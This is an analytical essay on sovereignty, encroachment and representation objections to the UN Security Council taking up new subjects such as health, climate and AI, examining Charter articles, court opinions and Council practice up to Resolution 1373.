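# Sovereignty and encroachment objections to the UN Security Council taking up new threats

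## The Security Council, the other UN bodies and the recurring objection

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states. Its founding treaty, the 1945 Charter of the United Nations, divides the work among several bodies and gives the fifteen-member Security Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. Since 2000, governments have also brought the Council subjects very unlike the wars and border disputes of its early years, such as HIV/AIDS, Ebola, climate change, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence. Each time, some states have objected that the subject belongs to a different UN body, that Council action would intrude on their sovereignty, or that fifteen states should not decide for 193. Diplomats use the term "encroachment" for the complaint that the Council is taking over subjects the Charter gives to other UN bodies.

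### What each body does and whom it binds

UN members agree in Article 24 of the Charter that the Security Council acts on their behalf when it deals with peace and security, and they agree in Article 25 to carry out its decisions. The Council can therefore bind every UN member, including those with no seat on it. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, published *The UN Security Council Handbook* in 2019. In the foreword, the organisation's director, Karin Landgren, calls the Council's creation "a radical act" because states gave up part of their sovereignty to it.

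China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. Three of the elected seats go to Africa, two to the Asia-Pacific, two to Latin America and the Caribbean, two to Western European and other states, and one to Eastern Europe. The elected members in 2026 are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia.

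All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly and have one vote each. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations on it, but it may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is handling it. Important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need a two-thirds majority, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly controls the UN's budget, and its decisions on finances and internal organisation are binding, while its other resolutions are only recommendations.

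The Assembly elects the 54 members of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) for three-year terms, and ECOSOC decides by simple majority. It commissions studies and makes recommendations on economic, social, health and related matters, prepares draft treaties for the Assembly, and coordinates the specialized agencies. It works under the Assembly's authority and, like the Assembly, can only recommend.

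The specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization, are separate organisations that governments created by treaty and then linked to the UN. Each has its own members, voting rules and budget, and what it can demand of a state depends on the treaty that the state signed.

This allocation of subjects is the Charter's division of labour, and much of the objection's force comes from the inequality between the bodies. If a subject moves from the Assembly to the Council, 178 states lose their vote on it, and the outcome may bind them instead of being a recommendation.

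### Nine votes, five vetoes and no veto on procedure

Under Article 27 of the Charter, procedural decisions, which concern how the Council conducts its business, need nine of the fifteen votes. All other decisions also need nine votes, but any permanent member can veto them by voting against them. An abstention is not a veto, and neither is a permanent member's "no" vote on a draft that would have fallen short of nine votes anyway.

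Any seven members can defeat any proposal by voting against it or abstaining. The ten elected members, voting together, could win a procedural vote against all five permanent members. Because the decision to hold a meeting on a subject is procedural, a permanent member that opposes a debate on climate change cannot veto the debate, only a resolution that comes out of it.

### From informal talk to binding orders

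"Taking up" a subject can mean anything from an afternoon of speeches to sanctions that every state must apply. The table lists formats and products from lightest to heaviest, with the written texts in the order given by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Glossary* of Council terms.

| Format or product | What it is | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Arria-formula meeting | An informal meeting outside the Council's programme, with no official record and no outcome | Nobody; a member can only stay away |
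| Briefing, debate or open debate | A formal public meeting with an official record | Seven members, in a procedural vote |
| Remarks to the press; press statement | Points or a short text that the Council's president reads to journalists | Any one member |
| Presidential statement | A formal text that the president issues with the agreement of all fifteen | Any one member |
| Resolution | A text that members vote on; it may recommend or oblige | One permanent member, or any seven members |
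| Resolution under Chapter VII | A resolution that can impose sanctions or authorise force | One permanent member, or any seven members |

The Arria-formula meeting is named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in March 1992. A UN definition from the 1990s, reproduced in Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*, describes these as "not formal meetings of the Security Council", which one or more members convene to hear outside views on matters within the Council's competence. An objector can therefore still argue that a topic falls outside that competence. The format's main attraction is that its organisers need nobody's permission. In PassBlue's *Does the UN Security Council Have an Arria Formula Problem* (2021), a news article, one interviewee complained that some members "hold the Security Council hostage" and that Arria-formula meetings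 were the only way round them. Estonia's ambassador, Sven Jürgenson, said in the same article that even China and Russia had started holding them.

Formal meetings on new subjects are usually open debates, at which states outside the Council may also speak. The presidency rotates monthly among Council members in English alphabetical order, and the president largely chooses the topic. Most open debates therefore concern a thematic issue, meaning a general subject rather than a particular country or conflict. The Swiss glossary lists around twenty thematic issues on the agenda, alongside some thirty countries and regions. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods*, Guyana devoted the main event of its June 2025 presidency to poverty and underdevelopment, which are central to ECOSOC's work.

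Only the five permanent members can veto a resolution, but a presidential statement needs the consent of all fifteen members, so any elected member can block one alone. The Swiss ministry holds that presidential statements, like resolutions, can bind states. This is a generous reading of most statements, since Article 25 covers the Council's decisions and a typical presidential statement expresses concern or encouragement without deciding anything.

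Chapter VII of the Charter gives the Council its coercive powers. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace under Article 39, it can order measures such as cutting trade, transport and communications under Article 41, and it can turn to military force under Article 42. According to Security Council Report's handbook, the Council need not specify the article under which it acts and has sometimes left this ambiguous. This feeds suspicion, because a government that reads a mild first resolution on a new subject cannot always be sure what later resolutions will build on it.

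### Who objects and who proposes

Two groups of developing countries make much of this argument. The Group of 77 (G77), which dates from the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in 1964, is their main negotiating bloc at the UN on economic questions and often speaks jointly with China. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025), its foreign ministers wrote that the G77 and China represent two thirds of the world's nations, which is also the share of votes needed to decide an important question in the General Assembly. These countries can win there if they vote together but have no comparable advantage in the Council, so they have a clear interest in which body takes up a subject, whatever the legal merits. The G77 protested by letter in 2007 when the Council first debated climate change.

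The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), which began among states that wanted to stay out of the Cold War blocs, has long complained of encroachment by the Security Council. It traces its principles to conferences at Bandung in 1955 and Belgrade in 1961. It had 121 members in October 2025, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2025), a news report on a meeting of its ministers in Kampala. In the Non-Aligned Movement's *Letter dated 3 February 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Malaysia* (2006), the movement told the Council's president of its concern over "continuing encroachment by the Security Council" on the powers of the Assembly and ECOSOC. It repeated the complaint in the Non-Aligned Movement's *NAM statement on preventive diplomacy* (2021). Heads of state and government used the same phrase in the final document of their January 2024 summit, where the Non-Aligned Movement (2024) also undertook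 to "oppose and stop" attempts to move issues from the Assembly or ECOSOC to the Council. The wording stayed nearly identical over eighteen years, which suggests a fixed position more than a reaction to any one subject.

The leaders complain that the Council does too little within its proper field as well as too much outside it. In the same 2024 document, they expressed grave concern that the Council fails to act on genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and they wanted the Assembly to step in when the Council fails to do so.

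Russia, China and India object most regularly, along with many developing countries. India belongs to the NAM and usually aligns itself with the movement's statements. Russia and China hold vetoes, so neither can claim to lack a voice in the Council. New subjects tend to come from European states, from small island states in the case of climate change, and from South Korea, which pressed cyberattacks and AI during its 2024–2025 term. *"Arria-Formula" Meetings Convened by the Member(s) of the Security Council* (2025), a list kept by the UN's political affairs department (DPPA), gives a fair picture of who proposes new subjects. In January 2025 the United States convened a meeting on commercial spyware with fifteen co-sponsors: eleven European states, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. No African or Latin American state co-sponsored it.

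The sides are not fixed, however. Guyana belongs to the G77, as do many of the small island states that want the Council to discuss climate change. NAM members sit on the Council themselves. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* (2021), a note on a website about Council procedure, listed Gabon, Ghana, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates for 2022. According to Security Council Report, China and Pakistan convened their own Arria-formula meeting in June 2026, on how well states implement Council resolutions.

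### Three claims inside one objection

What diplomats call "the" objection contains three separate claims.

**The competence claim** is the legal objection that the Council has no authority over a subject because the Charter gives it to another body. In their 2024 document, the NAM leaders argued that Article 24 "does not necessarily" give the Council authority over matters that fall to the Assembly and ECOSOC, including norm-setting, legislation, budgets and writing definitions. They also accused the Council of using thematic issues to extend its mandate into areas that pose no threat to international peace.

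**The sovereignty claim** concerns what the Council might do to a state. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which is why a Council resolution worries governments more than an Assembly one. In February 2026, China stated the general principle on behalf of 49 states. The group demanded respect for sovereign equality and non-interference in internal affairs, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the group also asked that Council sanctions do as little harm as possible to civilians and third states.

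**The representation claim** is that the Council's fifteen members, five of them permanent and with vetoes, are too few and too unequal to act for everyone. The NAM leaders asked for more developing countries on the Council, in proportion to their numbers in the Assembly. India's delegate, C. P. Joshi, argued in October 2026 that no other UN organ is as universal or representative as the Assembly (The Tribune, *Revitalization of UNGA should be part of broader UN reforms*, 2026).

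Speakers with only a few minutes in an open debate often combine all of these claims, and the vocabulary makes that easy. "Sovereign equality", the first principle in Article 2 of the Charter, can mean that no state may dictate to another, which supports the sovereignty claim, or that every state deserves an equal say, which supports the representation claim. Leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement used the phrase in the second sense when they asked for a larger Council. The movement's ministers placed it beside non-intervention and territorial integrity in the *Kampala Declaration* (2025), where the first sense is the natural one.

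The claims need to be considered separately because a good answer to one can leave another unanswered or strengthen it. Free Press Journal's *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*, a July 2026 news report, describes a proposal by a group that includes Canada, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye to expand the Council to 27 members. Expansion would partly answer the representation claim, but it would not address the objection that the Charter gives health or climate to other bodies, since the larger Council would have the same legal powers as the current one of fifteen.

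If supporters of a debate show convincingly that a pandemic can be a threat to the peace, they answer most of the competence claim but strengthen the sovereignty claim, because finding a threat to the peace allows the Council to impose sanctions. If they promise instead that the Council will only discuss the subject, they ease the fear of sanctions, but a state that thinks the subject belongs to the General Assembly will see the discussion itself as encroachment. An open debate lets any of the 193 UN members ask to speak, but only the Council's fifteen members vote on any text that follows.

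## Whether the Charter keeps new subjects from the Council

The competence claim is the only one of the three that lawyers can check against a text. No article of the United Nations Charter mentions climate, computers or AI, and none lists the subjects that the Security Council may discuss. Both sides therefore argue from a dozen general provisions and from how courts and UN bodies have interpreted them since 1945.

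### The case for the Assembly, ECOSOC and the agencies

Objectors usually begin with Article 10, which gives the General Assembly a broad right of discussion that covers even the powers of the other UN organs. Under Article 11, the Assembly may also consider general principles of cooperation on peace and security, and any specific question in that field that a state brings to it. Article 13 requires the Assembly to commission studies and make recommendations on economic, social, cultural, educational and health cooperation.

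Articles 55 to 60 form the Charter's chapter on economic and social cooperation. Article 55 commits the UN to promote higher living standards and solutions to international economic, social and health problems. Articles 57 and 58 deal with the specialized agencies. Article 60 makes the Assembly, and ECOSOC under it, responsible for all this work, and Article 62 sets out ECOSOC's powers. Article 60 is the most useful of these provisions to an objector because it assigns responsibility for a field, whereas Articles 10 and 62 only permit a body to act in it.

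A less obvious argument rests on the opening words of Article 55, under which the UN is to promote living standards, health and other goals to create the "stability and well-being" that peaceful relations require. The drafters evidently believed that poverty and disease could lead to conflict, yet they gave both to the Assembly and ECOSOC. If so, a Council member who shows that drought or an epidemic makes war more likely has not shown enough to bring the subject before the Council, because the drafters accepted that link when they assigned the subject elsewhere.

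Two other provisions support the objection. Article 24 lists the chapters that contain the Council's specific powers (VI, VII, VIII and XII) and omits IX and X, the chapters on economic and social work. Under Article 59, when that work needs a new specialized agency, the UN should start negotiations among the states concerned to create one. An objector can fairly say that the Charter has a procedure for new subjects that does not involve the Council.

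In *The Security Council's Encroachment on the Jurisdiction of Other UN Bodies*, Gordanić (2020) argues from Articles 10, 11 and 24 that AIDS, climate change and human rights are primarily the responsibility of the General Assembly, ECOSOC and the UN agencies. But Gordanić also concedes that no Charter provision limits what the Council may do in relation to the other main organs. That concession weakens the objection to the Council acting, because Article 10 shows only that the Assembly may take up climate change, which nobody disputes. To show that the Council may not, objectors need either a word such as "exclusive", which none of these articles contains, or a good reason to imply one.

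Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British judge at the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, wrote in a 1962 case about peacekeeping costs that a charter can only give functions exclusively to one organ because that organ's precise make-up matters (*Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*). A possible argument against the Council taking up new subjects is therefore that the drafters gave economic and social work to the Assembly because every state votes there, so moving it to the Council's fifteen members would defeat their purpose. However, Fitzmaurice was writing about functions that a charter has already made exclusive, and he declined to express a final view. His remark gives a reason why exclusivity would matter, but does not show that the Charter makes this work exclusive to the Assembly.

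Some governments have argued from the Charter's wording that certain subjects fall outside the Council's remit. In April 2017 the Council discussed human rights as a thematic issue for the first time. Gordanić reports that Kazakhstan pointed out that the Charter mentions human rights fifteen times but never in Chapter VII, and inferred that nobody may impose them on states by force. The same reasoning would exclude almost every subject, since Chapter VII refers to kinds of danger (threats to the peace, breaches of the peace, acts of aggression) and not to their causes. The United Kingdom argued at the same meeting that the Council could not fully carry out its responsibilities without addressing human rights.

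### The case for the Council

Defenders of a Council role rely first on Article 24, in which UN members give the Council "primary responsibility" for maintaining international peace and security. The phrase describes a purpose and does not list subjects. Article 34 also lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. "Friction" is a low threshold, and the Council investigates before it decides whether there is a danger. If it could discuss only subjects that already endangered peace, it could hardly use Article 34 at all.

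Article 39 sets a higher threshold, a threat to the peace, but leaves that term undefined, probably deliberately. Drawing on the work of the legal scholar Nigel White, Pobjie (2021) notes in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate* that early proposals for the Charter made such a finding conditional on a failed attempt to settle a dispute. The negotiators dropped the condition because they thought it would restrict the Council's discretion.

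Other provisions make sense only if more than one organ can deal with the same subject. Under Article 11 the Assembly may draw the Council's attention to situations likely to endanger peace. Under Article 65 ECOSOC may give the Council information and must assist it on request, which would be a strange duty if economic and social facts had no place in the Council. Objectors can also use Article 65 to argue that the Council should ask ECOSOC for any expertise it needs on health or trade and leave the policy to ECOSOC.

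Disarmament is the clearest example of a shared subject. Article 11 allows the Assembly to consider the principles that govern disarmament, while Article 26 makes the Council responsible for formulating plans to regulate armaments. The drafters gave the two bodies different functions within the same subject. A defender of the Council can argue that health is similar, with the Assembly, ECOSOC and the World Health Organization trying to improve it and the Council stepping in if an outbreak endangers peace. The analogy is imperfect because the Charter gives the Council an express role in regulating arms but none in health.

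Pobjie, who wrote as a researcher at a Max Planck institute in Heidelberg, offers a more systematic defence. Scholars have concentrated on Article 39 because it leads to enforcement, but in her view Article 24 sets the limits of the Council's mandate. She describes three levels of competence. The broadest comes from Article 24 and covers anything that endangers international peace and security. At the next level, the Council can investigate and make recommendations on a dispute or a situation that might cause friction. It can order sanctions or force only when there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

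Pobjie's account answers the argument that Article 24 lists only certain chapters. In its 1971 advisory opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that the list does not exclude implied powers, which the Council needs for its general responsibility but which no article spells out. But Pobjie also partly supports the objectors. She reads Article 24 as a limit on the agenda and notes that members have disputed whether the Council could consider HIV/AIDS or climate change at all. On her account, a Council member must therefore show a connection to international peace and security even to justify a debate.

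### Article 12 and the Assembly's right to recommend

Article 12 seems at first to give the encroachment objection legal force, because it bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is exercising its functions on it, unless the Council requests them. An objector can argue that whenever the Council takes up a subject, the Assembly's 193 member states lose their right to make recommendations on it, which would be a transfer of power in the strict sense.

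In its first years the UN applied the article in roughly that way, and the Assembly could make no recommendation on a matter still on the Council's agenda. The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), an advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, briefly describes this early practice. In 1949 the Assembly refused to recommend certain measures on Indonesia, partly because the Council was still dealing with the matter. The Council several times removed items from its agenda so that the Assembly could deal with them, including the Spanish question in 1946, incidents on the Greek border in 1947 and Korea in January 1951. Under such a rule the Council could perhaps have shut the Assembly out of a subject by debating it once and leaving it on the agenda.

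The Assembly then abandoned the rule that it could not make recommendations on a matter on the Council's agenda. It adopted recommendations on the Congo in 1961 and on the Portuguese colonies in 1963, when both matters were on that agenda but the Council had adopted no recent resolution on either. Later in the 1960s, in reply to a question from Peru, the UN's Legal Counsel said the Assembly understood the Charter's words "is exercising the functions" to mean exercising them "at this moment".

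In the 2004 proceedings, Israel argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers under Article 12 by asking for the opinion while the Council was actively engaged with the Middle East. The International Court of Justice observed that a request for an opinion is not in itself a recommendation, but it examined Article 12 anyway. It found that the two organs had increasingly dealt with the same matters in parallel, such as Cyprus, South Africa, Bosnia and Somalia. The Council tended to focus on security, while the Assembly often also considered humanitarian, social and economic aspects. The Court held that this accepted practice was consistent with Article 12.

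Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the Court arguably went further than it needed to, since it had already found that the request was not a recommendation. But its reading confirms four decades of the Assembly's own practice, which the Assembly has no reason to give up.

Article 12 supports the complaint even less when the issue is thematic. The phrase "dispute or situation" fits a war in a particular place much better than climate change or AI in general, and the article restricts only the Assembly's recommendations, not its discussions. If the Assembly may act on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict while the Council is handling it, it can certainly keep making recommendations on emissions after the Council has debated them.

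Article 12 could still matter in a narrow case, such as if the Council were negotiating a response to one state's cyberattack on another and the Assembly wanted to recommend a different response that same week. Outside such cases, the Assembly may lose attention and influence when the Council takes up a general subject, but Article 12 does not protect it from that loss.

### What the courts decided about limits

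The International Court of Justice's main ruling on how the Charter divides work between the Council and the Assembly arose from the reverse complaint, that the Assembly was encroaching on the Council. *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), also an advisory opinion, concerned whether the costs of two UN operations were expenses that the Assembly could divide among all members. The Assembly had set up a force in the Middle East in 1956 with the consent of the states involved, and the Council had authorised an operation in the Congo in 1960. Opponents argued that only the Council may decide on action for peace and security, so the Assembly could not oblige members to pay for it.

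The International Court of Justice answered that the Council's responsibility is "primary" but not exclusive. Only the Council can order coercive action. Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary, and the Court took "action" to mean only coercive action. The Assembly has its own powers over peace and security that do not involve coercion.

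The overlap between the Council's and the Assembly's responsibilities helps states that want the Assembly to step in when the Council fails, as the Non-Aligned Movement's leaders demanded in 2024. It is less helpful to an objector who wants to keep the Council out of health or climate change, because overlap makes it harder to argue that these subjects belong exclusively to other UN bodies. The objector can reply that the Charter provides for overlap in only one direction. Article 11 expressly gives the Assembly a role in peace and security, but no article expressly gives the Council a role in economic and social policy.

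The International Court of Justice also presumes that the UN has not exceeded its powers when it does something appropriate to one of its stated purposes. If the wrong organ did it, the act was "irregular" as a matter of internal structure, but the resulting cost might still be a UN expense. National legal systems often have a procedure for testing whether a government's act is valid, and the Court noted that the UN has none. In 1945 the drafters had rejected proposals to give the Court the final say on what the Charter means. The Court concluded that each organ must, "in the first place at least", determine its own jurisdiction.

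The Court was deciding a case about money, and its wording allows for some later check. Still, a government that thinks the Council has no authority over a subject must first make that argument to the Council.

In 1995, Duško Tadić, a defendant before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. In an argument resembling the representation claim, he said that the General Assembly had taken no part, and that its participation would have guaranteed full representation of the international community. The prosecution answered that the tribunal could not review the Council's acts. The tribunal's Appeals Chamber held that it could, but only to settle its own jurisdiction.

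In upholding the tribunal's creation, the ICTY judges held that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39, but not an unlimited one. A treaty created the UN, so the Council cannot go beyond the powers of the organisation as a whole, and further limits may come from the "internal division of power" within the organisation. They regarded a threat to the peace as "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, but held that a finding of such a threat must at least stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter.

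The words "internal division of power" help objectors, because the judges used them to describe a possible source of legal limits on the Council. But the judges wrote only that limits "may" come from the Charter's division of labour, and they did not specify any. They also did not need to decide how far the Council's discretion extends, because fighting in the former Yugoslavia had begun long before the Council created the tribunal, and Tadić had conceded by the time they ruled that a threat to the peace existed. They would have had to decide how far that discretion extends in a case about disease or climate change.

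A court challenge to the Council taking up a new subject would be hard to bring. The ICTY judges observed that the wider the Council's discretion, the less room a court has to review it, and they quoted the International Court of Justice's statement in the Namibia opinion that it has no power of judicial review over UN organs. Tadić obtained a ruling because the Council's tribunal was prosecuting him, but a government that objects to a debate has no equivalent route. Pobjie cites the legal scholar Erika de Wet, who would let states reject illegal resolutions as a last resort. That would be a remedy against binding orders, but it would not help a state that objects to a discussion.

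### What the Council claimed for itself in 1992

On 31 January 1992 the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. The presidential statement from that meeting, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), identifies "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" as threats to peace and security. Pobjie considers the statement arguably the ideological foundation of the Council's later expansion into new subjects, and reports that no UN body had previously given "international peace and security" such a broad meaning.

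Taken alone, that sentence supports the Council's defenders, but the next one favours the objectors. The Council's members wanted the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies", to give these problems the highest priority, and they claimed no task for the Council. In the same text they also called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security, but there they committed themselves to act, promising "appropriate measures" if the International Atomic Energy Agency notified them of violations.

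In the 1992 statement, the Council's members, including China and India, described economic and ecological instability as a threat to peace without taking this as a reason to act themselves. A government that resists a Council debate on climate change can therefore accept that climate change threatens peace and still hold, consistently with the statement, that other bodies should respond. Because the statement contained no decision, it is useful mainly as evidence of what all fifteen members, five of them permanent, could accept together.

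### Narrow and wide readings of "threat to the peace"

On the narrow reading, Article 39 covers armed conflict between states or the imminent prospect of it. Hans Kelsen, a jurist and early commentator on the Charter, observed that "international peace" ordinarily means that states do not use force against each other. Kenneth Manusama, a later legal scholar, adds that people historically linked the phrase with war between states, not disorder within them. Pobjie, who discusses both, counts Manusama among the scholars who consider HIV/AIDS outside the Council's mandate.

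Gordanić supports a narrow reading largely because she thinks so many things might count as threats that a wide reading invites abuse and legal uncertainty. She suggests that a new Charter might one day define threats in more detail, and so in effect admits that the present Charter does not settle the matter.

Kelsen only partly supports the objectors, because he also held that the Council has complete discretion to decide what constitutes a threat to the peace. A lawyer can think the words have a narrow meaning and still think nobody is entitled to correct the Council when it reads them more broadly.

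The Council's practice moved away from the strictest form of the narrow reading, a change Pobjie dates from the 1960s resolutions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In 1991 the Council treated the flight of Kurdish refugees from northern Iraq as a threat to international peace and security, and in 1992 it did the same with the human tragedy caused by the conflict in Somalia. By 1995 the ICTY judges regarded it as settled that a civil war could be a threat to the peace. From 2001 the Council also described general phenomena, including international terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, as such threats.

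These examples do not rule out a more moderate version of the narrow reading, since nearly all of them involve weapons, armed groups or the collapse of public order. Michael Matheson, an American legal scholar, holds that the Council has called internal crises threats to the peace when they could plausibly lead to international conflict or destabilise neighbouring countries. A civil war easily meets that test, but a rise in average temperature would need further argument to qualify.

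Supporters of the wide reading think the meaning of the term has changed. Negri, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, refers to an evolutionary interpretation of Article 39 that covers new economic, social, humanitarian and ecological challenges. Christian Tomuschat wrote in a leading commentary on the Charter in 2012 that the previous edition's narrow understanding of international peace and security had to be abandoned. Goodwin, in *The UN Security Council and Non-Traditional Security Threats*, finds that the Council's mandate has evolved significantly since the late 1990s. She is much less confident that the Council can use this mandate well, and its failures over COVID-19 lead her to expect little from it on climate change.

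Robert Cryer, another legal scholar, describes a move towards protecting the common interests of humanity, so that a serious violation may count as a threat wherever it occurs. A more cautious view is that the Council still protects states against violence and has only recognised more causes of it. Pobjie does not decide which of these views best describes the Council's practice, though she finds that its health resolutions rely heavily on links between disease and conflict.

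The cautious version is much easier to reconcile with the rest of the Charter. Under it, peace still means the absence of violence, and disease or drought matters to the Council as a possible cause of violence, so the Assembly and ECOSOC keep their own work. If peace simply meant human well-being, every task in Article 55 would also be a task for the Council, and the drafters would have had little reason to assign those tasks to the Assembly and ECOSOC in Article 60.

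Pobjie also distinguishes a "threat to international peace and security", which brings a matter within the Council's general mandate under Article 24, from a "threat to the peace", which triggers Chapter VII. Diplomats use the two phrases almost interchangeably. Gordanić reports that de Wet raised the same point about the Council's first AIDS debate in 2000, in which the United States spoke of a "security threat". If AIDS was only a security threat, the Council could not take binding action under Chapter VII.

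The distinction would suit many governments because it would let the Council discuss a new subject without moving closer to sanctions. But the Council does not use the phrases consistently. As Pobjie acknowledges, the Council's resolutions on Somalia, Rwanda and Haiti referred to a threat to international peace and security and still provided for measures under Chapter VII. A cautious state therefore cannot assume that the longer phrase rules out coercion.

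The wide reading depends more on practice than on the text, so it matters whose practice counts. Under the general law of treaties, the parties' later practice can help establish what a treaty means if the parties accept that practice. Georg Nolte, who studied the question for the UN's International Law Commission, held that acceptance requires at least acquiescence. By objecting each time, NAM states avoid acquiescing, which makes it harder to argue that the Charter's meaning has changed with their consent. Inger Österdahl replies that all members consented to the Council's way of making decisions when they accepted the Charter, so even divided votes count as relevant practice.

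The evidence that states accept the Council taking up new subjects is mixed. The Council's 2014 resolution on Ebola had the support of 130 states. In the same year, the NAM asked the Assembly to include a paragraph on avoiding encroachment in its resolution on reforming its own work. According to Gordanić, the proposal caused much debate between the NAM and the United States, the European Union and Japan, and they did not reach consensus. The Assembly settled for a text that states on either side could vote for, which described the relationship between the organs as "mutually reinforcing and complementary", with full respect for the functions of each.

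### Discussing, recommending and deciding

The legal objection is weakest when the Council only discusses a subject. A debate takes no power from the General Assembly, which remains free to debate the same subject, and Article 34 allows the Council to investigate situations before it knows how dangerous they are. The subject still needs some link to international peace and security, so an objector can reasonably ask the Council's members to state it. If they can, little in the Charter prevents the discussion.

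Recommendations are more debatable, because the Assembly and ECOSOC also make them. A Council text urging all states to cut emissions or share vaccines does much the same job as an ECOSOC text under Article 62. The Council also has less express authority for such a text than for a debate. Article 36 lets it recommend ways of settling a dispute or a similar situation, but a general subject has no parties and nothing to settle. Defenders must rely on the implied powers that Pobjie finds in Article 24. The legal argument against general policy advice from the Council is respectable, although the stakes are modest because states can ignore the advice. The argument is much weaker against a recommendation about a particular conflict in which disease or drought plays a part.

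The strength of the encroachment objection to a binding decision depends on what the Council decides. The objection is weak when the Council finds that a particular crisis threatens the peace and orders measures in response, because no other UN organ can order coercive measures, so the Council is not taking over another organ's function. The target state may still object strongly on grounds of sovereignty.

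The competence claim is strongest when the Council makes general and permanent rules for all states. Under Article 13 the Assembly encourages the development of international law, and under Article 62 ECOSOC may draft treaties for the Assembly, and each state is then free to join or refuse them. When the Council legislates, it bypasses both bodies and removes that choice. Article 39 provides for measures "to maintain or restore" peace, which fits a response to an identifiable danger better than a permanent code. The NAM's leaders therefore had a stronger case in 2024 when they complained about norm-setting and legislation than when they complained about thematic issues in general.

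Objectors would have even more reason to worry if the Council could bind states without finding a threat to the peace. The International Court of Justice accepted in the Namibia opinion that decisions outside Chapter VII can be binding, depending on a resolution's wording, the discussions that led to it and the articles the Council invoked. Pobjie builds on this to argue that Article 24 alone may support binding orders, as long as they are not coercive. Her possible example is the Council's demand for a global ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic, though she considers it unclear whether that demand was binding.

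The argument has the odd result that the general words of Article 24 would let the Council give orders about a situation that is only likely to endanger peace, even though Article 36 lets it only make recommendations about such a situation. An objector can reasonably ask why the drafters would have limited the Council so carefully in Article 36 if Article 24 removed the limit. That question would make it very difficult to defend binding rules on emissions or laboratory safety adopted under Article 24 without a finding of a threat to the peace.

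## Sovereignty and unequal representation

Governments that object to a Council debate on a new subject are often less worried about the debate than about what could follow it. The debate might lead to a presidential statement, the statement to a finding that the subject threatens the peace, and the finding to sanctions or permanent rules, so some states resist meetings that could do them no direct harm. The Charter allows this progression, and the Council's record gives some idea of how often it happens.

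### From agenda item to binding order

Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out Council decisions, so a government cannot refuse one the way it can refuse to sign a treaty. Under Article 103, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. A Council decision could therefore override part of an agreement on cyberattacks that governments had spent years negotiating in another forum.

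The main protection against encroachment by the Council is Article 2(7), the Charter's ban on intervention in domestic affairs. The ban does not cover Chapter VII enforcement, so a government that wants to write its own laws on laboratories or computer networks has good reason to resist a finding of a threat to the peace in either area.

Article 2(7) gives states little basis for objecting to a mere debate. In 1946 India asked the General Assembly to discuss South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin. South Africa replied that this was a domestic matter, but the Assembly debated it and adopted a resolution. Since then, UN bodies have generally assumed that discussing a subject does not amount to intervening in it. The range of matters that count as domestic has also shrunk. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in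 1923 that this range depends on how international relations develop. A state that has signed a treaty on emissions can no longer easily call its emissions a purely domestic matter.

The article also protects states from the whole UN, not only the Council. A government that considers AI policy domestic has as much reason to keep it from the Assembly as from the Council, and the United States takes roughly this position when it rejects global governance of AI by international bodies. Most developing countries, however, want the Assembly to deal with such subjects, so their sovereignty objection is really to Article 25 and Chapter VII.

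The Charter does not require the Council to move gradually from an agenda item to a statement, a threat finding and Chapter VII measures. The early stages still matter because diplomats reuse agreed wording, and a government that accepted a phrase in a mild text finds it awkward to reject the same phrase in a stronger one.

The Council's treatment of weapons of mass destruction went through these stages over twelve years. In the presidential statement of January 1992, which imposed no duties on other states, all fifteen members called the spread of such weapons a threat to international peace and security. In April 2004 the Council debated a draft resolution on the same subject that would bind every state under Chapter VII. Angola cited the 1992 statement in support, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). The second part of the record shows that Australia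 cited it that afternoon as a reason why the subject fell within the Council's mandate. The 1992 statement thus helped to justify imposing duties on all states.

### Two resolutions that bound every state

The Council moved faster on terrorism. In October 1999 it called on states to cooperate against terrorists, and on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on the United States, it adopted Resolution 1373. The resolution requires every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and report to a new committee of the Council. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. With one vote, the Council imposed them on all the other states, which had been free to ignore the treaty.

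Chapter VII resolutions were common before Resolution 1373, but they dealt with particular crises. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) describes how the Council administered territories, created war crimes tribunals, drew borders and settled compensation during the 1990s, each time in connection with a conflict in a particular place. Resolution 1373, by contrast, created general and abstract obligations. It names no country, has no end date, and would still apply if the group behind the 2001 attacks disappeared.

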